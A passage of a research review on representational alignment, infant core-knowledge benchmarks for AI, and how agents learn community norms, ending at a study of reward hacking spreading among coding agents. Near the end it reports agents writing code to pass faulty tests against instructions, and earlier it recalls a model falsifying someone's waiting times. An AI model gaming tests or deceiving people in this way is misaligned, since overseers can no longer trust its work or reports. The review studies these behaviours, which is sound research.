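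The agents in the study use a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two actions. They predict the score of a new action from the scores of actions they have already tried, giving more weight to similar ones. In the simplest case that Wynn and Sucholutsky analyse, an agent has tried two actions and a third is equally similar to both. The predicted score is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_{\text{new}}\,(y_1 + y_2)}{\sigma^2 + c_{\text{old}}}$$

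where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known scores, *c*new is the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, *c*old is the similarity of the old ones to each other, and σ² is the similarity of an action to itself.

Suppose people rate actions from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and the agent has learned scores of 10 for stealing a quarter and 15 for not paying the taxi driver. Measured from neutral, these are −40 and −35. With σ² = 1, *c*old = 0.5 and *c*new = 0.6, the prediction for stealing candy is 0.6 × (−75) ÷ 1.5 = −30, or 20 out of 100. An agent that puts *c*new at 0.3 instead of 0.6 predicts 35, 15 points too high. An agent that makes an equally large mistake about *c*old, putting it at 0.2, predicts 12.5, only 7.5 points too low.

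Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and Sucholutsky derive the same pattern for any number of actions. Errors grow as representational alignment falls, and mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones increase error more than mistakes about how the old ones relate to each other. However, they measure error as the distance between the agent's predictions and those the same agent would make with human similarities. This assumes that human similarities are a good guide to human values, which only an experiment can show.

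They first ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted an agent's similarities by varying amounts. The more accurate the similarities, the fewer immoral actions the agent took, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.80 for three types of agent. Below a certain level of alignment, the agents did worse than one that ignored similarity. But the uncorrupted similarities came from the moral scores themselves, so a perfectly aligned agent started with much of the information it was supposed to learn.

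For the main experiment, Wynn and Sucholutsky wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from a published collection of ethical scenarios. They asked 200 people to judge how similar the actions were and another 200 to rate them on ten aspects of value: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, and the effects on a person's popularity and social status. The agents' task was a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. In each round, an agent picked one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's average human rating. It learned for 1,000 rounds with half of the 50 actions and then had to choose among the other half without further feedback. An action with an average rating below 50 counted as bad.

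Wynn and Sucholutsky repeated this with similarity ratings from 20 language models, keeping the ratings fixed while the agents learned. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. When the agents were learning about morality, those with more human-like similarities earned more reward on the unfamiliar actions (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer bad choices (−0.69). Alignment also correlated with reward on unfamiliar actions for eight of the other nine aspects, at 0.23 to 0.61. The exception was difficulty, probably because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities. As the theory predicted, similarities between familiar and unfamiliar actions mattered most. For morality, alignment on those pairs had a correlation of 0.77 with reward, compared with 0.50 for pairs of familiar actions.

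The results were more mixed while the agents were still learning. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and Sucholutsky found that most of these were just below the cutoff of 50, and that the same agents made far fewer seriously bad choices. Making more minor bad choices but fewer serious ones is probably better for the people around the agent, so a simple count of bad actions is a poor measure of safety.

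A language model with more human-like similarities may also be better in other ways, so the correlations alone don't show that similarity improves performance. Two further tests make a causal link more plausible. When Wynn and Sucholutsky gradually blended each language model's similarities with the human ones, performance improved for every model. They also built a control agent that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. While learning about morality, it made 594 bad choices in 1,000 rounds, compared with 38 for an agent with human similarities. But text length has little to do with morality, so this comparison shows only that a relevant representation works better than an irrelevant one.

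Even an agent that judged similarity exactly as people do could fail on unfamiliar actions. When learning about compassion, it made 57 bad choices in 1,000 rounds, but 410 with unfamiliar actions. Wynn and Sucholutsky therefore describe representational alignment as "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, go further and call it a prerequisite. Another test in the same study counts against this. Nine language models chose actions directly from the text, and none averaged more than three immoral choices, including three versions of GPT-4 whose similarity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.30 to 0.40. Across the nine models, alignment correlated with reward at just 0.1. Wynn and Sucholutsky think the task was too easy for models with extensive training on human preferences.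 The ratings a language model gives on request may also poorly reflect its internal representations. Still, the result suggests that training a model's responses can produce acceptable choices without closely human-like groupings, at least on easy questions.

### Training answers or training categories

Harder questions include requests that disguise a harmful purpose. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, argue that people see through such disguises because of how they organise concepts. The paper draws on prototype theory, in which people represent a category around its central cases and treat other cases as more or less typical. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and mugging a stranger is a more typical case of harming someone than forgetting their birthday. A person can recognise an unfamiliar case by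 its similarity to the central ones, whatever its wording.

Li and colleagues examined 23 language models for this kind of structure. The models' internal representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or preserve differences in typicality within a category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problems.

This seems to conflict with the work summarised by Reblitz-Richardson, in which a broad understanding of morality formed during pretraining, but both may be true. A model can contain enough information to tell cruelty from kindness while most of its embedding encodes other things, such as topic and style. The embedding could then place cruelty to a dog closer to kindness to a dog than to cruelty to a colleague.

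In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, three of the same authors, Li, Teng and Wang (2026), tried to repair the structure in a single model. They built about 251,000 numerical descriptions of human moral judgments from Social-Chemistry-101, a dataset about everyday behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find moral features in the open model Qwen3-8B. They then changed how these features relate to one another to match the human data. The altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a benchmark of adversarial questions.

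That result leaves open whether the improvement came from changing the representations or simply from adding moral data. The later study addresses this with a matched comparison, in which the same 251,334 human annotations served two kinds of training:

- Standard behavioural alignment trained models to give the intended moral judgments in their responses.
- Representational similarity optimization, a method that Li and colleagues developed, changed the internal representations to match the categories in the human judgments. It did not train the models on any responses.

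Behavioural training taught the models to give the intended judgments, but it hardly changed their internal categories and left the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Training the categories improved the explicit judgments less, but it consistently made the models more robust across model sizes, benchmarks and kinds of attack.

Because the data were the same, the difference must come from how the training used them. This makes it better evidence than a correlation across existing models, which may differ in many ways. There is also a partial precedent in vision. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) point out in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* that some vision models with more human-like representations had resisted adversarial images better. The harm from behavioural training may be specific to this kind of training on moral judgments, and may not carry over to the broader safety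 training that commercial models receive. Since the two methods have different strengths, a developer might want to combine them.

The results suggest that moral training works better under pressure if it reaches a model's internal categories. They are weaker evidence for a particular order of layers, and don't show that a model must share people's ordinary concepts before it can learn their values. Wynn and Sucholutsky asked people only how similar two actions were, but moral considerations probably influenced the answers. Li and colleagues took their categories from moral judgments, so their method puts values into the representations directly.

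### What similarity judgments leave out

Similarity does not indicate which things are good. Suppose that three actions have moral scores of 10, 15 and 80, and that their similarity depends only on the differences between the scores, which are 5, 65 and 70. Reversing the scale changes the scores to 90, 85 and 20 but leaves the differences the same. An agent that sought out the worst actions could therefore judge similarity exactly as people do. In the bandit experiments, the agents learned what to pursue from feedback and used similarities to extend that feedback to new cases. They would presumably extend mistaken feedback in the same way. If a person accidentally rewarded one deception, an agent with human-like similarity judgments might conclude that other deceptions were welcome too.

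A high correlation can also hide a dangerous error. With 50 actions, each appears in only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4%. If a model placed one action at random but matched people on everything else, the overall correlation would still be about 0.96. That score would be misleading if the misplaced action could kill somebody. Developers who care about particular hazards would have to check the pairs involving them separately.

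Similarity also depends on the purpose. A robot tidying a room should group a toy dog with the other toys, but a robot evacuating a burning house should group a real dog with a child and ignore the toy. A single similarity matrix has only one number for each pair of objects, so it cannot represent both groupings. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't take context into account.

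Finally, two systems can agree for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the verdicts that language models and people reached on moral questions, and the kinds of reasons they gave. The strongest models agreed closely with the majority's verdicts, but their reasons differed systematically from people's. This supports examining more than a model's answers, as Li and colleagues did. But similarity ratings are also answers, and a model might rate theft and fare-dodging as similar because they tend to appear near the same words in text. Such a model could match people on familiar examples but fail on a theft described in unusual terms.

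### When human groupings are the wrong target

People's groupings are not best for every task. When the reward in the bandit task was the length of a description, the agent that grouped actions by length earned an average of 80 points per round while learning, and the agent with human similarities earned 70. In a less artificial case, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models on learning categories from one example each. The most and the least human-like models did better than those in between. A representation very unlike people's can still be useful if it differs from theirs in a consistent way, just as a compass that always points south still shows which way is north.

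In tasks like these, the correct answer doesn't depend on how people see things. Wynn and Sucholutsky argue that human values are different, because learning them is closely linked to seeing things in a human way. This is a good reason to prefer human groupings for moral concepts, but people don't all group things alike. In the study of vision models, individuals agreed with the majority on only 62% of the broad triplets. The aligned models agreed with the majority more often, so they match a composite that few people resemble. Each of Wynn and Sucholutsky's value ratings is an average over 20 people, all English-speaking internet users in the United States. A household robot would need to learn how its own household sees things, and an average might be a poor starting point for a family with different customs.

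Some human groupings are also mistaken or unjust. People long counted whales as fish, and some associate an ethnic group with crime. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that perfect alignment with people "may not always be desirable", and suggest that future work should learn from human knowledge without imitating human imperfections. A developer would then need a standard for deciding which groupings are imperfections. Biology provides one for whales. Facts about crime rates would not settle the ethnic case, since judging individuals by their group is wrong partly because it is unfair. The developer would have to rely on a value to correct the representations from which the agent is supposed to learn values.

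## Testing machines for the physical and causal knowledge of infants

A robot that groups objects exactly as people do may still pull a toy box out from under a tower of blocks, because knowing which objects are similar isn't enough to predict what will fall. Infants roughly understand how objects behave before they can speak. Some researchers believe that AI systems lack this understanding even when they can solve advanced mathematics problems, and that supplying it would make them more reliable and safer.

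### Core knowledge in infants

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that infants have at least six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, number, geometry, agents and social beings. The object system represents things as solid and moving along continuous paths. The agent system represents people and animals as causing events and acting efficiently towards goals, and the social system represents them as sharing experiences and forming lasting relationships. These systems work automatically and unconsciously, like perception, but they represent properties that nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of a wall the infant has never touched.

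Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method to find out what four-month-olds make of a partly hidden object:

1. An infant watches a rod whose middle is hidden behind a block, until the infant loses interest and looks less.
2. The researchers take the block away. On alternate trials, the infant sees either one complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them.
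3. Infants look longer at what strikes them as a change. If they had taken the rod to be a single piece, the two short rods should hold their attention longer.

When the rod stood still, infants looked equally long at both displays, so they had apparently not assumed whether the rod was whole or broken. When its visible ends moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the broken rod. In a follow-up experiment with infants in a moving chair, their responses depended on whether the rod moved through the room, not on whether its image moved across their field of view.

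The violation-of-expectation method applies the same reasoning to events. Researchers show infants a possible event and a similar impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If the infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers take this as a sign that they expected something else. Infants may also look longer because they find one scene more appealing. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) notes that researchers usually reduce this risk by first letting infants get used to similar scenes.

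Psychologists disagree about whether this knowledge is innate. Spelke argues that it is present from birth, because newborns can perceive a partly hidden rod as complete under some kinds of motion, and newly hatched chicks show similar abilities. Jean Piaget, who founded much of the field, thought that children gradually learn, by handling things, that hidden objects still exist. Others accept that the knowledge appears early but doubt that it is hardwired. Innate and learned abilities can be hard to separate even in animals. Before mice are born, spontaneous activity in their retinas resembles the flow of images that a walking animal sees, and this may tune their vision before they see anything.

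The dispute bears on whether developers should build core knowledge into AI systems or train the systems to acquire it. Whichever side is right, infants have much of this knowledge before they learn language, whereas language models learn mostly from text.

### Growing AI like a child

GrowAI, an open-source research community, wants to combine child development with the large-scale training behind current AI. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue for this in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, starting from two weaknesses of language models. The models fail at tasks that people find trivial. For example, GPT-4o miscounted single-digit quantities even though it solved problems that challenge professional mathematicians. The models can also fail at a task they normally do well when a small detail of it changes.

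Luo and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the order in which abilities develop. A child first learns that spreading out a row of coins doesn't add any coins, and arithmetic builds on that. Language models improve mainly by getting larger and training on more data, and may acquire complex skills without the simple ones underneath. Luo and colleagues don't think the design of these models prevents them from learning the basics, and propose generating large amounts of training data modelled on experiments with children.

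This dependency argument within the knowledge layer predicts that models will be weak at basic abilities, and that fixing these weaknesses will make their advanced abilities more robust. It also assumes that machine abilities depend on one another roughly as human abilities do. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this could be false, since a different kind of system might develop the same abilities in another way.

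### A test of twelve abilities

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests the first prediction with CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The team gave the questions to 230 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, using 11 different prompts. They ordered the twelve abilities by Piaget's stages of development. In the table, the first five come from infancy, the next four from childhood and the last three from the most advanced stage.

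| Ability (scores in %) | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: where one object ends and another begins | 86 | 87 | 79 | 81 |
| Continuity: objects persist as wholes across space and time | 79 | 63 | 64 | 61 |
| Permanence: unseen objects still exist | 88 | 53 | 57 | 74 |
| Spatiality: basic geometry of space | 76 | 68 | 61 | 65 |
| Perceptual constancy: a change of appearance need not be a physical change | 91 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
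| Intuitive physics: how things interact | 92 | 59 | 75 | 57 |
| Perspective-taking: what others see | 92 | 43 | 55 | 74 |
| Conservation: quantities survive rearrangement | 89 | 70 | 78 | 77 |
| Hierarchy: which categories include others | 72 | 58 | 75 | 50 |
| Intentionality: what others want | 82 | 85 | 88 | 35 |
| Mechanical reasoning: how a device will move | 88 | 78 | 85 | 58 |
| Tool use: which object serves a purpose | 92 | 97 | 98 | 92 |
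| Overall | 87 | 69 | 75 | 68 |

OpenAI's o1, the best model overall, beat people at tool use and at judging intentions, but trailed them by 31 points on permanence and 37 on perspective-taking. This fits the argument that models are strong on advanced abilities and weak on basic ones, but that argument describes the average better than it describes each model. The open model InternVL3-78B shows almost the reverse pattern for reasoning about other people, and six of the eight models that the team classed as reasoning models scored below 35% on intentions. The human scores also don't come from infants, who couldn't read the questions.

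Li and colleagues then found that scores on seven of the nine lower abilities rose significantly less with model size than scores on the advanced abilities, and that scores on perspective-taking fell. Training models to reason step by step made no significant difference to ten of the twelve abilities. Describing the relevant concept in the prompt before the question raised accuracy by more than 6%, which suggests that the models had some of the knowledge but did not always use it.

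Models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. The team rotated the answer options so that a model couldn't benefit from favouring a position, and they built 45 pairs of questions by a method they call concept hacking. The questions in each pair have the same wording, but the researchers changed the image so that the correct answers are opposite. For example, one question is about a bridge that seems to narrow as it recedes. A model that has merely learned to answer "the same width" to such questions will also give that answer for a bridge that really does narrow.

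Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but fell below chance on the altered images. Others did the opposite, which Li and colleagues interpret as lacking the concept, since a wrong answer can happen to match the reversed one. They conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts or keep their deficits, but also report no straightforward link between model size and susceptibility to the altered images. With 45 pairs, the method is better at showing that shortcuts exist than at measuring how they change with model size.

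The results don't settle whether advanced abilities depend on basic ones. Scores on permanence, spatiality and continuity correlated only weakly with most of the more advanced abilities. Li and colleagues infer that the models lack the developmental scaffolding that children have. But if models can do the advanced tasks without these foundations, machines may not need them. Luo and colleagues could reply that abilities acquired this way are brittle, which is their second prediction. To test it, researchers would have to improve a model's grasp of permanence, for example, and see whether its mechanical reasoning then survived small changes to the task. CoreCognition compares existing models, so it can't test this prediction.

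The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have improved on related tests. In *KidVis* (2026), which tests six basic visual abilities, GPT-4o scored 40%, its successor GPT-5 scored 67%, and children aged six and seven scored 95%. GPT-5 is no longer current, so the gap between today's models and children may be smaller than these scores suggest.

### Impossible events on video

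Video allows a closer match to the infant experiments. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 computer-generated videos to test models on whether objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path. Swerving is possible only if a brick is in the way, and rolling straight on is possible only if there is no brick, so a model can't succeed by always preferring one movement.

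A multimodal language model can simply answer whether a video is plausible. For a model that predicts video, researchers use its prediction error as a measure of "surprise":

$$S = d\big(p(f_C(x)),\, f_T(x)\big)$$

Here *f*C(*x*) is the model's encoding of the frames so far, *p* predicts the encoding of what comes next, *f*T(*x*) is the encoding of what actually came next, and *d* is the distance between the predicted and actual encodings. The impossible video should produce the larger error.

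In 2025, people judged 96% of the main set of videos correctly. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 56%, and the best video predictor, Meta's V-JEPA 2, reached 58%, where chance is 50%. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) cite higher scores for newer language models, 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini-4 Argon. The video predictors they tested themselves, including newer versions of V-JEPA, were still at chance.

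An older test, the original IntPhys benchmark, had seemed to show the opposite. An earlier V-JEPA model scored 98% on it, and many researchers took video prediction to be a promising route to intuitive physics. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that the impossible videos had been made by joining two separate renderings, whose faint background noise didn't match. A simple program that detected only the change in noise scored 99.8%. After the team repaired the videos, the best model they tested scored 70.8%, and V-JEPA 2.1 dropped from 92.4% to 64.6%.

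Another problem with prediction error is that it can be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) showed this in V-JEPA 2 with a falling ball. Below the ball was either a solid platform or an opening, and the ball either stopped at that height or kept falling. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the opening, where stopping was impossible, and on the platform, where falling further was impossible. A predictor that always predicts that falling objects will keep falling would show the same pattern. A single error threshold for detecting impossible events wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones.

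A model with a poor surprise score may still have the physical knowledge being tested. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read physical plausibility from the model's internal representations. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on IntPhys 2, while a probe that could follow changes over time scored 78%. Because probes learn from labelled examples, the higher score shows that a trained probe can extract the information, but not that the model uses it to make predictions.

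Some failures may come from how models receive video. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built a harder test, IntPhys-X, which requires combining sight and sound. When people saw only two frames a second, their accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were synchronised fell from 95% to 72%. Some of the AI models also receive only a few frames a second. In the hardest task, people and models had to work out from sounds alone how cups had moved and where a hidden ball had ended up. People managed this 84% of the time at full frame rate, and no model did better than chance, but the task requires much more than knowing that a hidden ball still exists.

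Developers may be able to train basic physical knowledge into a model that lacks it. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues, including Luo and Deng, fine-tuned a video model on 1.5 million short animations about hidden and solid objects. They gave this model and 13 others the first half of a clip to complete, and 20 people compared the results without knowing which model had made them. The fine-tuned model came third overall, and first among the four that continued a video directly from its last frames. It ranked first when a screen hid stationary objects but eighth when objects collided.

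The exam scenes came from the same 150 templates as the training clips, so the result doesn't show how far the learning extends to new kinds of scene. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the models differ in design, so training alone may not account for the gap. They didn't test whether learning about hidden objects improved any more advanced ability.

### What the world-model theorem does and doesn't add

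The theorem of Richens and colleagues proves that an agent able to reach enough multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This does not make such tests unnecessary or contradict the low scores above, because a model that answers questions or predicts video need not be an agent that meets the theorem's standard.

The standard requires the agent to achieve goals made up of many steps, but allows it to fail often. An agent that succeeds half as often as a flawless one has the same guarantee of accuracy if its goals have about twice as many steps. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

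The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from every state to every other. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a child's death, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the outcomes that matter most for safety.

Even where the theorem applies, the agent's world model may be nothing like a person's, because the theorem does not specify how the agent divides up the world. A model that tracks blocks and children could produce the same probabilities as one that tracks patches of colour.

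Such a model may also leave out some causes. Suppose that whenever a robot burns the toast, the smoke alarm rings and the child wakes at the same instant. To reach its goals in this house, the robot only needs to know that burnt toast leads to both, not whether the alarm or the smell wakes her. The difference matters once the family moves to a house where the alarm flashes instead of ringing. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs this kind of causal knowledge to adapt to new environments, but not to handle new goals in a familiar one.

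The procedure recovers how the environment actually works, which may differ from the agent's own model of it. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure can recover the agent's model instead, if one assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally given its beliefs. Rane and colleagues made a similar assumption to infer what a person had overlooked in a maze. People could use the recovered model to look for places where the agent's expectations differ from theirs, but only if they can understand the states the model uses.

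### Would this knowledge make AI safer?

Beyond reliability, GrowAI's *Growing AI like a Child, at Scale, Safely* calls for systems that "understand, care, and connect with us" and lists reducing existential risk among its research aims. The tests above measure what models can predict or answer, but none measures harm or care. They provide evidence that models lack core knowledge, but not yet that having it would make models safe.

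This knowledge would help prevent some accidents. A delivery robot without object permanence might drive on as soon as a toddler stepped behind a parked car. A kitchen assistant that is poor at perspective-taking might not warn a parent about a hot pan because it can see the pan and fails to consider that the parent can't. Perspective-taking would also help an observer recognise that Alice walked past the bakery because she didn't know the building was unlocked. In all these cases, the system could have the right goal and still do harm.

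Other failures don't come from missing knowledge. The small model that falsified Dana's waiting times had the true figure and had identified honesty as the right choice. Deceiving someone requires some idea of what they can see and believe, so better perspective-taking could make a dishonest system more effective. The programme could succeed completely on core knowledge and still leave this risk unchanged or worse.

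For preventing accidents, it matters little whether a machine acquires its knowledge as a child does. A robot with a depth sensor and a good physics simulator could avoid toppling the blocks without anything like an infant's concept of an object. Infants are also an imperfect standard. In one experiment that Spelke describes, young infants saw two quite different objects appear in turn from behind a screen. When the screen was removed, they found one object no more surprising than two. A robot that reasoned this way might look for only one child after seeing two go behind a sofa one after the other.

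Li and colleagues reply that core knowledge may reflect principles that any intelligent system would discover, since other animals have it too. If so, machines trained in other ways should eventually acquire it. That would make their benchmark a useful measure of progress but weaken the case for raising AI like a child.

There are still reasons to want knowledge in a form that people recognise. One is the dependency argument that, without shared categories, somebody would have to translate the rule about naps before the agent could apply it. Another is that people expect abilities to occur together as they do in humans. Someone who has watched a child work out how a set of gears will turn can safely assume that the child knows hidden objects still exist. The same assumption would have been wrong for o1, which scored 85% on mechanical reasoning and 57% on object permanence. A developer would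 have to test such a system's basic abilities one by one before putting it in charge of anything dangerous.

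## Learning a community's norms

A robot that can recognise a sleeping child and predict what will wake her still has to learn what her household objects to. Some objections are common to most households, and researchers first tried to teach these by collecting moral judgments. Others vary between homes, workplaces and countries, so an agent has to learn them on arrival.

### Teaching moral judgments

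*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. Language models had to predict widely shared moral judgments about these scenarios. This requires connecting knowledge of the physical and social world to value judgments, so the task presupposes that values build on a lower layer of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues described the ability of models at the time as promising but incomplete.

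Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Delphi gave the correct judgment in 92.8% of new cases, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. It also responded to context, judging it wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill one to save a child, and wrong to kill one to please a child. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was still biased and inconsistent.

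*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's training data mixed moral judgments with other kinds of advice. For example, Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", but this is a medical warning. Whether someone should do their homework can depend on what they want, what they hope to achieve or what the rules require, and only the rules make it an ethical question. A system that gives one verdict for all of these cannot separate a community's norms from good advice.

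Newer language models don't seem to need a special moral textbook. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) criticises both projects for testing only whether a model repeats survey subjects' verdicts. Lazar is more interested in whether a model can identify what matters in a scene. In an informal test, he told GPT-4 to imagine being an assistance robot near a woman with several shopping bags who was reaching for a small child's hand beside a car park. GPT-4's answer favoured carrying the bags over holding the child's hand, which might make parent and child uncomfortable, and acknowledged that the woman might decline help.

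According to Lazar, people need four things to behave morally: they must have moral concepts, organise them sensibly, be motivated to act on them and control their behaviour accordingly. Language models have met the first requirement, though perhaps only partly, since many of them separate moral categories poorly internally. The other three remain difficult, as the model that falsified Dana's waiting times showed.

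A care robot could not learn from ETHICS or Delphi which armchair in the common room belongs, by custom, to a particular resident. Nobody has written this custom down, and it may change when the resident moves out.

### Normative competence

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses the term normative competence for the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, had described this ability in more detail in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. A normatively competent agent detects social sanctions, attributes them to specific behaviours and adjusts its future actions. A sanction can be any penalty others impose for a behaviour, including mockery, silence and exclusion.

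Most alignment methods train a model towards a target that developers choose in advance, such as people's rankings of answers or a list of principles. Wynn and colleagues consider this insufficient because communities have norms about almost everything and those norms can shift quickly. Many norms are also arbitrary, like dress codes and greetings, so an agent cannot derive them from general principles. Even methods that represent the values of many groups usually record those values at a single point in time. Hadfield and her co-authors add that no set of instructions can cover every situation an agent will meet. People fill gaps in their contracts by looking to the norms and laws around them.

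This is an argument against relying only on a fixed target. An agent that learns a community's norms on arrival still needs some things fixed beforehand, including a habit of looking for norms and a reason to follow them.

To test for normative competence, Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms that a model is unlikely to have learned in training, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore". A small language model, the newcomer, discusses difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents that follow one of these norms. If the newcomer's message complies, the others share their reasoning, which improves its answers. If not, they reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the discussions go on.

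A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten discussions largely failed to learn the norms, even when it ran on a frontier model. The team therefore added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit imitates the other agents' messages without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in words and then applies it.
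- Contrastive compares accepted messages with refused ones.
- Theory of Mind estimates what the other agents believe and expect.

The modules helped, but the results depended heavily on which model they used. Average compliance was 69% with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit did best on average, at 61%, although it never identifies a rule.

Newcomers were much better at adding a symbol or phrase (61%) than at using a word an exact number of times (17%). Some of these failures probably have more to do with carrying out a norm than with learning it, since counting words is hard even for someone who knows the rule. When the norm was to open messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 2% of the time for "zorbax". Difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because anyone who understood the first norm could follow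 the second. Wynn and colleagues suggest that the way a model splits up words may matter as much as the complexity of the norm. If so, a fault in the representation layer is causing what looks like a failure to learn norms.

### The attribution problem

Real communities also have habits that nobody enforces. If one colleague writes in lowercase and all the colleagues end their messages with thanks, a newcomer has to work out which habit, if either, is a rule. Wynn and colleagues call this the attribution problem. To study it, they gave individual established agents quirks that didn't affect whether anyone replied, and counted how often the newcomer copied a quirk.

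Newcomers that followed the true norm better also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The module's description correctly required the bolt, but also a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which take sanctions into account, copied quirks somewhat less but didn't solve the problem.

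Copying everything may have been a reasonable strategy here, because it took little effort and the message probably included whatever the others required. But a newcomer could have found the rule by experimenting. Suppose that exactly one of four behaviours gets a reply. The newcomer can send a message with only two of them, see whether the others respond, and then test one of the two behaviours that could still be the norm. Two messages are enough to identify it, and sixteen behaviours would take four.

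To make copying a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues then introduced new quirks, such as opening with a sonnet and setting out at least twelve numbered steps, and limited every message to 200 words. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Accuracy and compliance dropped steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model, and by more than 50% with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at following norms. The team concludes that the models kept copying, because scores fell most where copying had been most common. This evidence is indirect, but it is supported by the fact that a newcomer that ignored the sonnets would have had plenty of room within the limit for a lightning bolt.

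In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in a different setting. Hadfield co-authored this study too, so the two studies are not fully independent. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated place such as a café or a clothing shop, where a red cross marks anyone who breaks a hidden norm, for example by leaving through the wrong door. It then has to complete errands in new situations without a single violation. The best language model succeeded in 55.3% of these tests, whereas an agent that simply took the shortest route would have broken the norm and failed every time.

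The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from watching others comply or be sanctioned, and further training hardly improved this. An agent with this weakness has to break a rule to learn it. That may be tolerable for a rule about who chooses the television channel, but not for one about who may open the medicine cabinet.

### Over-imitation in people

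Psychologists use the term over-imitation for copying actions that do nothing to achieve the goal. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which children copied useless actions because they took them to be norms, and copied them less when doing so had a downside. They argue that language models lack this selectivity.

Other research suggests that people are less selective about what they copy. Over-imitation, the copying of useless actions, appears between 18 months and three years of age and increases into adulthood, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, and it may help people learn rituals and conventions whose purpose they can't see. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy such actions even more faithfully than preschoolers do. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults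 who didn't know they were in an experiment copied so much that the researchers thought it plausible that they were copying almost indiscriminately.

People may copy others before they become selective about whom to copy. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, studied 89 preschoolers who had seen one person harm someone and another person help. At first the children copied both people equally, but once they knew of more than one way to do the task, they preferred to copy the helper. The important difference between people and current models may therefore be how readily they stop copying when they have a reason to. To compare them directly, researchers would have to give people the same discussions and word limit as the models.

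### When colleagues cheat

In *Reading the Room*, the established agents all follow the norm, so copying them is fairly safe. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies what happens when an agent's colleagues break a written rule.

The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. In many experiments, agents could also see a record of their teammates' submissions, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

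| What GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
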